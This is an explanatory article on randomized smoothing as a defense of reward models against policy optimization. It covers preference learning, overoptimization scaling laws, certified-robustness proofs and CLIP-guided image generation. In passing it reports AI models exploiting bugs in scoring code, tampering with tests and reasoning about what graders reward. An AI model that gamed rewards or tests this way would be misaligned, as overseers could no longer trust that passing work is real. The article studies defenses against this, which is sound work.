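# Randomized Smoothing as a Defense of Reward Models Against Policy Optimization

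## Reward models, the policies trained on them, and the idea of averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing replaces a machine learning model's output at one input with the average of its outputs over many randomly perturbed copies of that input. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by slightly altering pixel values. The averaging comes with a proof that small enough alterations will fail. A reward model takes a prompt and an AI system's answer and returns a score meant to predict how much a person would like the answer. Developers train chatbots and other language models to get high scores, and this training tends to find answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake. Smoothing the reward model is one possible remedy, but whether it works depends on what kinds of mistakes training finds and how it finds them.

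### How a reward model learns from pairs

People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field for statisticians. Reward models therefore learn from comparisons. In the survey's running example, language models were asked who the South African president is. One answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

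The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. Write r(x) for that number, where x stands for the prompt and the answer together. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose that partway through training the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The loss for this pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice. The annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer, so the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator had chosen the Zuma answer, the loss would have been 1.70, and the training step would have pushed the two scores in the opposite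 direction, more than four times as hard. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine only relative scores, and only for the kinds of answers that annotators saw. A high score for an unfamiliar kind of answer is an extrapolation, but it can't be identified as one from the score alone.

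### Two ways of using the score

The policy is the language model that developers train on these scores, seen as a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. In reinforcement learning the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update, is among the most common algorithms. The usual objective is to maximize

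average r(x) − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is the policy before reward training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. The constant τ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that without a penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

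This objective has an exact solution, which shows how much damage an error can do. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r(x)/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 0.5, if one answer scores 1.5 points above another, the policy multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e³, about 20. It does so even if the 1.5 points are a mistake, so an additive error in the score becomes a multiplicative error in the policy.

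The alternative, best-of-n, needs no training. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The standard formula for its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for four answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the method to an auction, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring answer is likely to be one that the reward model overrates, and this becomes more likely as n grows. Raising n, lowering τ and training for longer all increase what researchers call optimization pressure.

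### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. Measuring it requires some access to the true reward, but collecting enough human judgments is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, a method that later work has copied. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

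The small model's score went up and stayed up. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α captures the early gain and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the policy is worse than at the start once d exceeds twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still held at n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More preference data also helped, though the reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their training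 settings.

Gao and colleagues also analyzed a case directly relevant to smoothing, in which the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, each point of apparent gain brings half a point of real gain on average, so the true reward never turns downward. Since the gold score did turn downward, they concluded that either the noise was less well behaved than this or something else caused the decline. They attributed it mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

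Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under best-of-n selection and some regularity assumptions, the true reward can change direction at most once as n increases. They titled the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although it also allows the true reward to improve steadily. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and studied how much a policy can gain from preference data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows like the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their best-of-n measurements closely fit the predicted dependence on the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40 percent. More labels therefore make a reward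 model safer to optimize, but slowly, so defenses that change the reward model in some other way could still help.

The decline can be drastic. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO for one pass through the data. The reward model's score kept rising, but another language model, judging the answers and correcting for length, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's only 0.1 percent of the time. A rate of 50 percent would have meant no change.

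Reward hacking was still unsolved in 2026. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, described leading models that exploited bugs in scoring code while showing awareness that users did not want this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found no remedy that holds up as capabilities grow, and mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

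Much of this recent cheating has nothing to do with a learned reward model. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish exploiting surface features, such as length or politeness, from tampering with tests, logs and tools. Smoothing a reward model could not stop an agent from rewriting the tests used to grade it. Smoothing could conceivably help in a case Rogero recounts, in which OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to comparable answers that didn't. The models trained with it began mentioning them more, their outputs were used to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins.

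### The policy as an attacker

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In the classic case, from 2013, tiny changes to a photograph, unnoticeable to a person, make an image classifier name the wrong object. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, explained what this means for reward models in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

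The post begins by noting that the best image classifiers were still vulnerable to attack after nearly a decade of intense research, and that highly skilled systems in other domains were vulnerable too. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97 percent of its games. A later version of the opponent won 76 percent of its games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

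A reward model is a system that helps train another system. The danger to such a helper depends on whether the main system has an incentive to exploit it and whether it is able to. Reinforcement learning creates the incentive, because it trains the policy to maximize the reward model's output. The post calls this "an inherently adversarial relationship". The adversary does not need to be sophisticated to succeed. Many algorithms for finding adversarial examples are far simpler than the networks they defeat, and the adversary here may be nothing more than the training algorithm, which strengthens whatever scored well. The post rates the risk for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model as high, in a table it describes as subjective. Its most concrete evidence is that reward models for language give high scores to gibberish, which is why developers need the KL penalty.

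Developers can collect fresh human judgments while the policy trains and use them to correct the reward model, which then has to be right only about the answers the policy is currently likely to produce. Gao and colleagues derived from their curves, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting a training run into k rounds with a new reward model for each would add βd log k to the final gold score. The FAR.AI post warns that the policy may find errors faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people too. It argues that training methods that tolerate a vulnerable helper, such as a reward model, are more promising than making the helper robust, because many attempts at robustness had made only modest progress.

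A policy is only roughly comparable to an attacker. Someone attacking an image classifier starts from a given picture and may change it only a little, while a policy can write any answer at all. An attacker also intends to cause an error, which a policy need not. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. Models are now closer to that point. In 2026 OpenAI researchers wrote that several frontier models, partway through training, reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without special prompting.

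### Averaging over noise

If a policy resembles an attacker, a defense against attackers may carry over. The smoothed reward is

g(x) = E[r(x + noise)]

where E denotes the average over random draws of the noise. In the standard version the noise is Gaussian, independent in every coordinate of x, with standard deviation σ, the noise level. In practice one draws a number of noisy copies of the input, scores each with the original reward model and takes the mean. The policy then trains on g in place of r. The formula assumes that x is a list of numbers to which one can add other numbers. An image already has that form. A sentence does not, and researchers have proposed several substitutes.

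Averaging shrinks errors that are narrow compared with the noise but barely changes broad ones. Suppose r takes a one-dimensional input and is correct everywhere except on an interval of width 0.02, where it is 10 points too high. At the middle of that interval, with σ = 0.1, only about 8 percent of the noisy copies land inside, so g is too high by 0.8 points. If the interval has width 1 instead, practically every noisy copy lands inside it, and g is too high by the full 10 points.

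Label smoothing has a similar name to randomized smoothing, but it changes the data from which the reward model learns. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) replaces each annotator's all-or-nothing preference with a probability and updates it as training proceeds.

Adding noise to the score, r(x) + noise, leaves the input unchanged. If the noise averages to zero, the mean over many draws is r(x), including its errors. Without averaging, best-of-n would tend to pick answers whose scores the noise happened to raise.

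An ensemble averages several reward models' scores on the same input, whereas smoothing averages one model's scores on many inputs. An ensemble cancels errors on which its members differ but not errors they share, and adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Researchers at FAR.AI add that a system could combine flaws aimed at different members in a single answer.

Opinions about the smoothed reward fall into three camps. The first values averaging because it comes with a proof that small changes to an answer can raise its score by only a limited amount. The second holds that averaging helps even without a proof, because it flattens the reward and leaves training fewer sharp peaks to climb. The third holds that the errors that matter are broad, such as a bonus for long or flattering answers, and that averaging over nearby inputs does not remove them.

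## The view that averaging gives a provable limit on exploitation

The case for certification starts from a long run of failed defenses. Researchers proposed ways to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples and showed that they withstood existing attacks, but other researchers then broke them with stronger ones. A certificate is a proved bound on how much a decision or score can change under a stated set of perturbations, so it covers every attack within that set, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the bound for smoothing with Gaussian noise that later work builds on.

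Researchers developed the smoothing theorem for image classifiers, and others extended it from classes to numbers in work on object detectors, image quality and age estimation. The case for certifying a reward model's scores is therefore an inference from neighboring fields, and none of these researchers trained a language model against a certified reward.

### A radius within which the decision cannot change

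A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes. Its smoothed version takes a vote: it runs the classifier on noisy copies of x and returns the class that comes up most often. Let p_A be the winning class's share of the vote and p_B the runner-up's share. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input whose distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

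Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared changes in each coordinate. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 80 percent to 20 percent gives a radius of 0.42, and a vote of 99 percent to 1 percent gives 1.16.

For photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1.0 can turn one pixel from black to white, or change a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Their smoothed classifier was provably right on 49 percent of test images against every perturbation of length up to 0.5. At the time no other certified defense had worked on images of that size. Salman, Yang and colleagues raised the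 figure to 56 percent in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) by training the underlying classifier on attacks designed for the smoothed one.

The noise is far larger than the attacks it guards against. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it a distance of about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random change masks the small deliberate one.

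### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The theorem holds for any classifier. Cohen and colleagues proved it by considering all the classifiers that could have produced the observed vote and finding the one that is easiest to fool.

Suppose there are two classes, and A wins 80 percent of the vote at x. An attacker moves x by δ, a change of length ‖δ‖. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the new vote depends on how the classifier labels the new cloud. The only known fact about the classifier is that it labels 20 percent of the old cloud as B. The worst case is the placement of that 20 percent that gives B the most votes in the new cloud.

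Every point z has a weight in the old cloud and a weight in the new one, namely the probability density of a noisy copy landing there. Assigning z to class B uses up some of the 20 percent, in proportion to the old weight, and wins votes in proportion to the new weight. The points to choose are those with the highest ratio of new weight to old. For Gaussian noise this ratio is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

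The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. It rises in that direction and stays constant at right angles to it. The most harmful region for class B is therefore a half-space, everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For any other region with the same old weight, swapping some of its points for points farther along δ would give B more votes without changing that weight. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, uses the same reasoning to find the most powerful test for telling two distributions apart at a fixed false alarm rate.

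For class A to hold 80 percent of the old cloud, the boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84 noise levels from x. Moving x toward the boundary by ‖δ‖ leaves a gap of 0.84 − ‖δ‖/σ noise levels, so A's new share is Φ(0.84 − ‖δ‖/σ). This share falls to one half when ‖δ‖ reaches 0.84σ, which is the radius. With more than two classes, the winner's share can fall to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) while the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The gap between the terms inside Φ closes by 2‖δ‖/σ, so the formula for R has a factor of one half.

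A classifier with a flat boundary in exactly that place could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Two earlier groups had proved smaller radii for the same votes. For a two-class classifier with a flat boundary, R equals the true distance to it. For other classifiers, R can be much smaller than the true distance. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

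### From votes to scores

A reward model returns a number rather than a class, but if that number always lies between 0 and 1, the same proof works with average reward in place of vote share. The reward function that is easiest to exploit gives 1 to everything on one side of a flat boundary and 0 to everything on the other.

Salman and colleagues put this in a general form. For any function r with values between 0 and 1, and with g as its smoothed version, Φ⁻¹(g) is 1/σ-Lipschitz. That means that when x moves by some distance, Φ⁻¹(g(x)) changes by at most that distance divided by σ. Applying Φ to both sides turns this into a ceiling on the score:

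g(x + δ) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(g(x)) + ‖δ‖/σ )

Their proof bounds how steep g can be at a point where its value is known. The slope in a given direction equals the average of the reward times the noise in that direction, divided by σ². For a fixed average reward, this is largest when all the reward lies on the far side of a plane, which is the same half-space case as before. The maximum slope is about 0.4/σ and occurs where g = 0.5, so doubling the noise level halves it.

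Suppose an answer has a smoothed reward of 0.6, the noise level is 0.5, and an attacker can change the answer by a distance of up to 0.5. Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253, and the change can add at most 0.5/0.5 = 1. Since Φ(1.253) is about 0.895, the smoothed reward cannot exceed about 0.895 after the change, whatever function r is. Subtracting 1 instead shows that it cannot fall below about 0.228. The table gives the ceiling for other starting scores and distances.

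| Smoothed reward at x | Ceiling after a move of 0.5σ | Ceiling after a move of σ | Ceiling after a move of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.389 | 0.764 |
| 0.3 | 0.490 | 0.683 | 0.930 |
| 0.6 | 0.774 | 0.895 | 0.988 |
| 0.9 | 0.963 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

The ceiling helps over short distances but is nearly worthless beyond 2σ, unless the starting answer has a very low score. It holds between any two inputs, including those unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where scores are least reliable. An answer with a smoothed reward of 0.9 is at least 2.56σ away from every answer with a smoothed reward of 0.1, so a policy cannot find a high-scoring near-copy of a low-scoring answer, however it searches.

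### Rewards without a ceiling

The bound on the average depends heavily on the range of the scores, and reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed range. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the bound for scores between any two limits, which is found by rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, applying the formula and scaling back. If rewards run from −10 to 10, a smoothed reward of 2 rescales to 0.6, and a move of one noise level could raise the reward from 2 to as much as 7.9. If they run from −100 to 100, the same move could raise it from 2 to about 69. If the reward has no upper limit, the formula doesn't limit the increase.

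A better proof would not help, because the average can rise that much. Suppose r is 0 everywhere except beyond a flat boundary three noise levels from x, where it is 1,000. Only 0.135 percent of the noisy copies of x land beyond the boundary, so g(x) is 1.35. If x moves to the boundary, half of the copies land beyond it and g rises to 500, an increase that the average at the original x barely indicated.

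A developer could clip the reward at some maximum, or use a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. The certificate then applies, but the policy learns little from differences among answers near the maximum. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) avoided the need to bound the scores by replacing the mean of the noisy scores with their median. They wanted to certify object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes around objects in a picture.

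In the example with the 1,000-point region, the median of the noisy scores at x is 0. It stays at 0 until x has moved the full three noise levels. The general rule is that if x moves by at most ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the old noisy scores:

lower percentile: Φ(−ε/σ)
upper percentile: Φ(ε/σ)

If x moves by one noise level, the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original noisy scores. The proof treats "the score is below this threshold" as a yes-or-no classification, so the theorem for classifiers limits how fast its probability can change as x moves. Applying this to every threshold gives limits on the percentiles. If the noisy scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the median can move by at most s‖δ‖/σ, even though the certificate for the mean gives no bound in this case.

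The median also handles narrow errors better than the mean does. The error that left the mean 0.8 points too high in the earlier example would barely move the median. But an error that covers more than half of the copies can shift the median by its full size, so the median is no better than the mean against broad errors.

Among existing uses of certificates, image quality assessment is the closest to reward modeling. Neural networks in this field predict how people would rate a picture, and developers of image-processing software use the predictions to compare and train programs. Reward hacking occurs here too. Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stochastic BIQA* that a developer can raise the predicted rating without improving the picture, and that software trained to increase it produces visible artifacts.

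The method of Shumitskaya and colleagues takes the median score over 2,000 noisy copies of the picture and gives certified upper and lower limits on it. A small additional network removes most of the noise from each copy before the original network scores it. Without this step, smoothing made the scores agree less well with human ratings. Shumitskaya and colleagues also trained a denoising program with the smoothed score as its objective, and reported that this worked well. This is the closest example in this literature to training a policy on a certified reward, although a denoising program can produce a far narrower range of outputs than a language model.

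*FS-IQA* (2025) uses the same median theorem but adds the noise to the scorer's features, the internal numbers the network computes from the picture. The certificate then covers changes to the features up to a given length. A certificate for pictures also requires knowing how far a change in the picture can move the features. A reward model computes features from its input too, so one option for text could be to add Gaussian noise to those features.

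### Using more than the average

The certificate for the mean uses only the reward's average over the noise around x. A developer who has scored thousands of noisy copies has much more information, which researchers have used to prove tighter limits.

Kumar and colleagues use the whole distribution of noisy scores. Suppose a classifier gives its top class a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy. Gaussian noise can reach any input, so the score must be 0.55 almost everywhere, and no perturbation can change the average. The basic certificate allows for scores of 1 on 55 percent of the copies and 0 on the rest, so it certifies only a tiny radius. To avoid this, Kumar and colleagues divide the range of scores into levels, treat "the score is above this level" as a vote, bound each vote separately and add up the results.

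Using the distribution of scores can lower the limit considerably. Suppose that, for the earlier answer with a smoothed reward of 0.6, half of the noisy copies score 0.5 and the other half 0.7. After a move of one noise level, at most Φ(1) = 84 percent of the copies can score 0.7. The smoothed reward then cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.84, or about 0.67, whereas the basic certificate gave 0.895. Estimating the distribution from a finite sample raises the limit somewhat.

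A certificate can also use the slope of the smoothed score at x. A gentle measured slope rules out a worst-case reward function that would make the slope steep. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) derives the best possible certificate from the value and slope together. Even when the slope is zero, x may sit between two flat regions of the wrong class. Their effects on the slope cancel at x, but an attacker can still gain by moving toward either region.

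For the same answer with a smoothed reward of 0.6, measuring a slope of zero lowers the ceiling after a move of one noise level from 0.895 to about 0.75. For a classifier that wins 90 percent of the noisy vote, a slope of zero raises the certified radius from 1.28σ to at most 1.64σ. The benefit shrinks as the measured slope grows and disappears when the slope is as steep as the half-space allows. Levine and colleagues describe the possible gains as relatively small, and they proved that no better certificate can be obtained from these two quantities.

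Slopes have turned out to be more useful for models that output numbers. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, asked how far the average can move if one knows the variance C of the noisy scores. They looked for the worst function of any kind, with no limit on its values, and obtained a formula for the radius within which the smoothed score changes by less than a tolerance ε:

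R = σ √( ln(1 + ε²/C) )

If the tolerance equals one standard deviation of the noisy scores, R is 0.83σ. A move of length σ can change the smoothed score by at most 1.31 standard deviations of the noisy scores, or 0.85 if the slope at x is also known to be zero. A reward model whose scores vary little under noise therefore gets a tight certificate even if its scores have no maximum.

Zhang and Frank tested the method on a network that estimates how far an image of a handwritten digit has been rotated. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, using the mean, the variance, the slope and the known range of angles gave an average certified radius of 0.210. Leaving out the slope reduced it to 0.090, and the best earlier method for regression reached 0.120. On a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph, with a tolerance of six years, the average radius was 2.15 with the slope, 1.65 without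 it and 0.82 for the earlier method.

These certificates are weaker guarantees than the ones based on votes. Exact formulas bound the sampling error for a vote, but for a variance Zhang and Frank relied on an approximation that becomes accurate only as the sample grows. In 2 of 100 test cases, an attack succeeded inside the certified radius. The variance is especially hard to estimate when a reward has rare, very high peaks. In the example with the 1,000-point region, a developer who drew 1,000 noisy copies would have a 26 percent chance of missing the region entirely and therefore estimating a variance of zero.

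### Certifying a preference

Choosing the better of two answers is a two-class classification problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses this to connect reward modeling to randomized smoothing. Its certificate covers changes to the reward model's parameters, with the answers held fixed. The original randomized smoothing theorem can also cover changes to the answers without modification.

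Treat two answers A and B as one long input. Add independent noise to both, record which one the reward model scores higher, and repeat. If A wins 90 percent of these noisy comparisons at σ = 0.5, then p_A is 0.9, p_B is 0.1, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A keeps its majority as long as

√( ‖δ_A‖² + ‖δ_B‖² ) < 0.64

where δ_A and δ_B are the changes to the two answers. An attacker who can alter only B has the whole 0.64 to spend on it. One who alters both equally can move each by about 0.45. The reward needs no maximum, because only the winner of each comparison counts.

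The certified order is the order by majority vote, which can differ from the order of the smoothed rewards. Suppose every noisy copy of A scores 2, while nine in ten noisy copies of B score 1 and the tenth scores 100. A wins 90 percent of the comparisons, but B has the higher average, 10.9 against 2. A policy trained on the average would learn to prefer B, and the certificate for the vote would not prevent this. The developer would have to train on the results of the noisy comparisons to benefit from the certificate.

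A milder version averages the Bradley-Terry probability that A is the better answer, which keeps some information about how strongly the reward model prefers A. It also solves the range problem, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1. If the average probability over noisy copies is 0.9 at σ = 0.5, the score certificate guarantees that it stays above 0.5 within the same joint radius of 0.64.

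### A bound that does not depend on the attacker's skill

The proof uses only the reward model's outputs, so a developer could certify a reward model of any size and design, including one that another company runs and the developer can only query. Few other kinds of certificate allow this. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial, compares the alternatives. Checking a standard neural network exactly is NP-complete, which in practice rules it out for large networks. Networks that limit their own sensitivity layer by layer give a certificate in a single run, but developers have to build and train them that way from the start. Smoothing works on an existing reward model, but it needs many runs per score, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. It can also certify models whose outputs are not single numbers. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series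 Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) applied it to forecasting models that output probability distributions.

For reward hacking, the most valuable property of the certificate is probably that it holds regardless of the attacker's method. Within the radius, the same limit on the score applies to best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning and a direct search with full knowledge of the reward model. A defense that developers have only tested against today's policies may fail against a more capable one. With a certificate, a more capable policy may be better at finding the highest score within the radius, but that score still cannot exceed the limit.

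Actual protection may also exceed the proved amount, since the certificates allow for worst cases that real networks seldom resemble. Zhang and Frank attacked their digit-rotation network and found that the smallest successful perturbation was on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius. The gap was even wider for object detectors. Chiang and colleagues could certify an average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, of only about 4 percent under attack, compared with about 49 percent for the original detector without an attack. Yet when they ran an established attack on the smoothed detector, it lost only 1.1 percent of its recall, the share of objects that it finds. This result is encouraging but not proof, because the attack may have been too weak to reveal the real danger.

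The guarantee concerns only changes in the score, so a score can be stable and still be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it remains confidently wrong about neighboring inputs. Similarly, a reward model that greatly overrates an answer will also overrate the answers around it, and smoothing may certify all of those scores as stable.

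The certificate limits how much overrating a policy can add by moving away from an answer that the reward model scores correctly. Suppose the smoothed reward of 0.6 is correct and the policy alters the answer by one noise level without improving it. The new score can be too high by at most 0.295. The limit on exploitation is therefore only as accurate as the starting score, and it applies only to answers close enough to the original.

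## The view that a flatter reward helps even without a proof

A certificate limits how fast the score can rise over short distances, but training can take a policy much farther, where no bound applies. Averaging could still help there, because policies usually improve in many small steps, each guided by local differences in score. If averaging makes those differences a better guide to quality, the policy may end up with better answers.

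Smoothing should help if false peaks in a reward model are narrow and real quality changes slowly. Two nearly identical pictures are usually about equally good, so if one scores far higher, the gap is probably an error. Averaging the reward over nearby inputs shrinks such gaps and leaves slower changes mostly intact. This makes the reward flatter, meaning that it changes little when the output changes slightly. Most of the evidence comes from image generation, where people can see what the optimizer has produced.

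### Small errors with steep slopes

An error can be too small to matter as a score and still ruin the search for a better answer. Suppose true quality rises by 1 point for every unit of x, and the reward model adds a ripple 0.1 points high:

r(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x)

The score is never wrong by more than 0.1 points, but its slope varies between −4 and 6. An optimizer that follows the slope uphill stops at the top of a nearby ripple, less than 0.13 units from where it started.

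Gaussian averaging leaves the straight part of r unchanged and multiplies the ripple by e^(−(50σ)²/2), which is 0.044 when σ = 0.05. The slope of the smoothed reward then stays between 0.78 and 1.22, so no false peaks remain and the optimizer can keep climbing. This changes where the search ends, even though averaging changes each score by less than 0.1 points.

If the ripple were ten times as wide, the same noise would shrink it by only 3 percent. Averaging therefore works best when the noise is wider than the errors and narrower than the real differences in quality. The main objection to this view is that averaging does not reduce an error at all if it rises steadily over a long distance.

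Researchers who don't need a certificate can choose their perturbations more freely. For example, they can crop or recolor a photograph, which usually preserves its subject, even though the theorem for Gaussian noise gives no radius for either change. They can also use far fewer perturbed copies, often a few dozen per step, because they only need a usable slope, not a tight bound.

### Turning a dog into a cat

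CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a picture matches a caption. It converts each into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. People soon combined CLIP with existing image generators such as BigGAN, which turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. An optimizer can adjust the code until the picture gets a high CLIP score for a given caption. CLIP acts as the reward model here, although it learned from captioned pictures rather than human preferences.

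Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, found that this search tended to produce pictures that scored high but had little to do with the caption. They ran two tests to find out why. In the first, they changed the pixels of an ordinary picture very slightly in the direction that raised its CLIP score. The new picture looked almost identical but scored much higher. In the second, they gave the optimizer the caption "A photo of a cat" and started it from a generated picture of a dog. The score rose, but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colors.

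The second test is more informative about policies because the optimizer could only produce pictures that BigGAN can make. The optimizer still exploited CLIP, even though its search was restricted to fairly natural pictures.

Their remedy, AugCLIP, replaces the score with its average over randomly altered copies of the picture:

AugCLIP(caption, picture) = E[CLIP(caption, altered picture)]

The alterations change the colors, shift the picture, resize it or blank out a patch. With the averaged score, the small pixel changes no longer worked, and the optimizer quickly turned the dog into a white cat. Raising the averaged score also raised the original CLIP score by about as much as optimizing CLIP directly, but optimizing CLIP directly did not do the same for the averaged score. The optimizer could therefore have reached a picture of a cat with a high CLIP score from the start, but following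 the slope of the original score took it to a different picture.

Liu, Gong and colleagues explain that a small change must now fool CLIP on most of the altered copies at once, which is much harder than fooling it on one picture. They also cite Cohen and colleagues' work on smoothed classifiers as evidence that averaging makes a score harder to attack. They argue that the alterations do little harm to the score's meaning because CLIP's training pictures already varied in color, position and viewpoint.

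They then generated pictures for 30,000 captions and measured how often a model picked the right caption out of 100. One version of the test used CLIP as that model, and the other used a separate model that the search had not optimized against. BigSleep is an earlier program that also combines CLIP with BigGAN.

| Source of pictures | Right caption according to CLIP | Right caption according to the separate model |
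|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream | 98.5% | 66.1% |

BigSleep's images scored higher than real photographs on CLIP but much lower on the separate model, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking. FuseDream's images scored nearly as well as real photographs on the separate model, but averaging was only partly responsible. The averaged score still had local peaks, so FuseDream also tried 10,000 random starting points and began its search from a combination of the best few.

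Averaging over altered copies was already in use for another reason, to make the optimization steps steadier. The method in *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) had been public since April 2021, some months before *FuseDream*. It takes many random crops of the picture, then flips, distorts and recolors them and adds Gaussian noise. Crowson and colleagues found that the direction computed from a single picture was very noisy. Most of a picture's meaning survives cropping and recoloring, so the average over many copies varies less from step to step. They worried that a crop might cut out an important object, but this caused no trouble in practice. Averaging made the pictures more coherent, but patches of unwanted texture often remained, so they added a penalty on large values in the latent code to remove them.

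Both methods perform nearly the same calculation, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the original score is a good objective and only the steps are noisy, smaller steps should help as much as averaging. If the original score has false peaks, smaller steps will only follow it to those peaks more precisely. The example in which the dog remained a dog supports the second explanation.

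### Averaging compared with retraining the scorer

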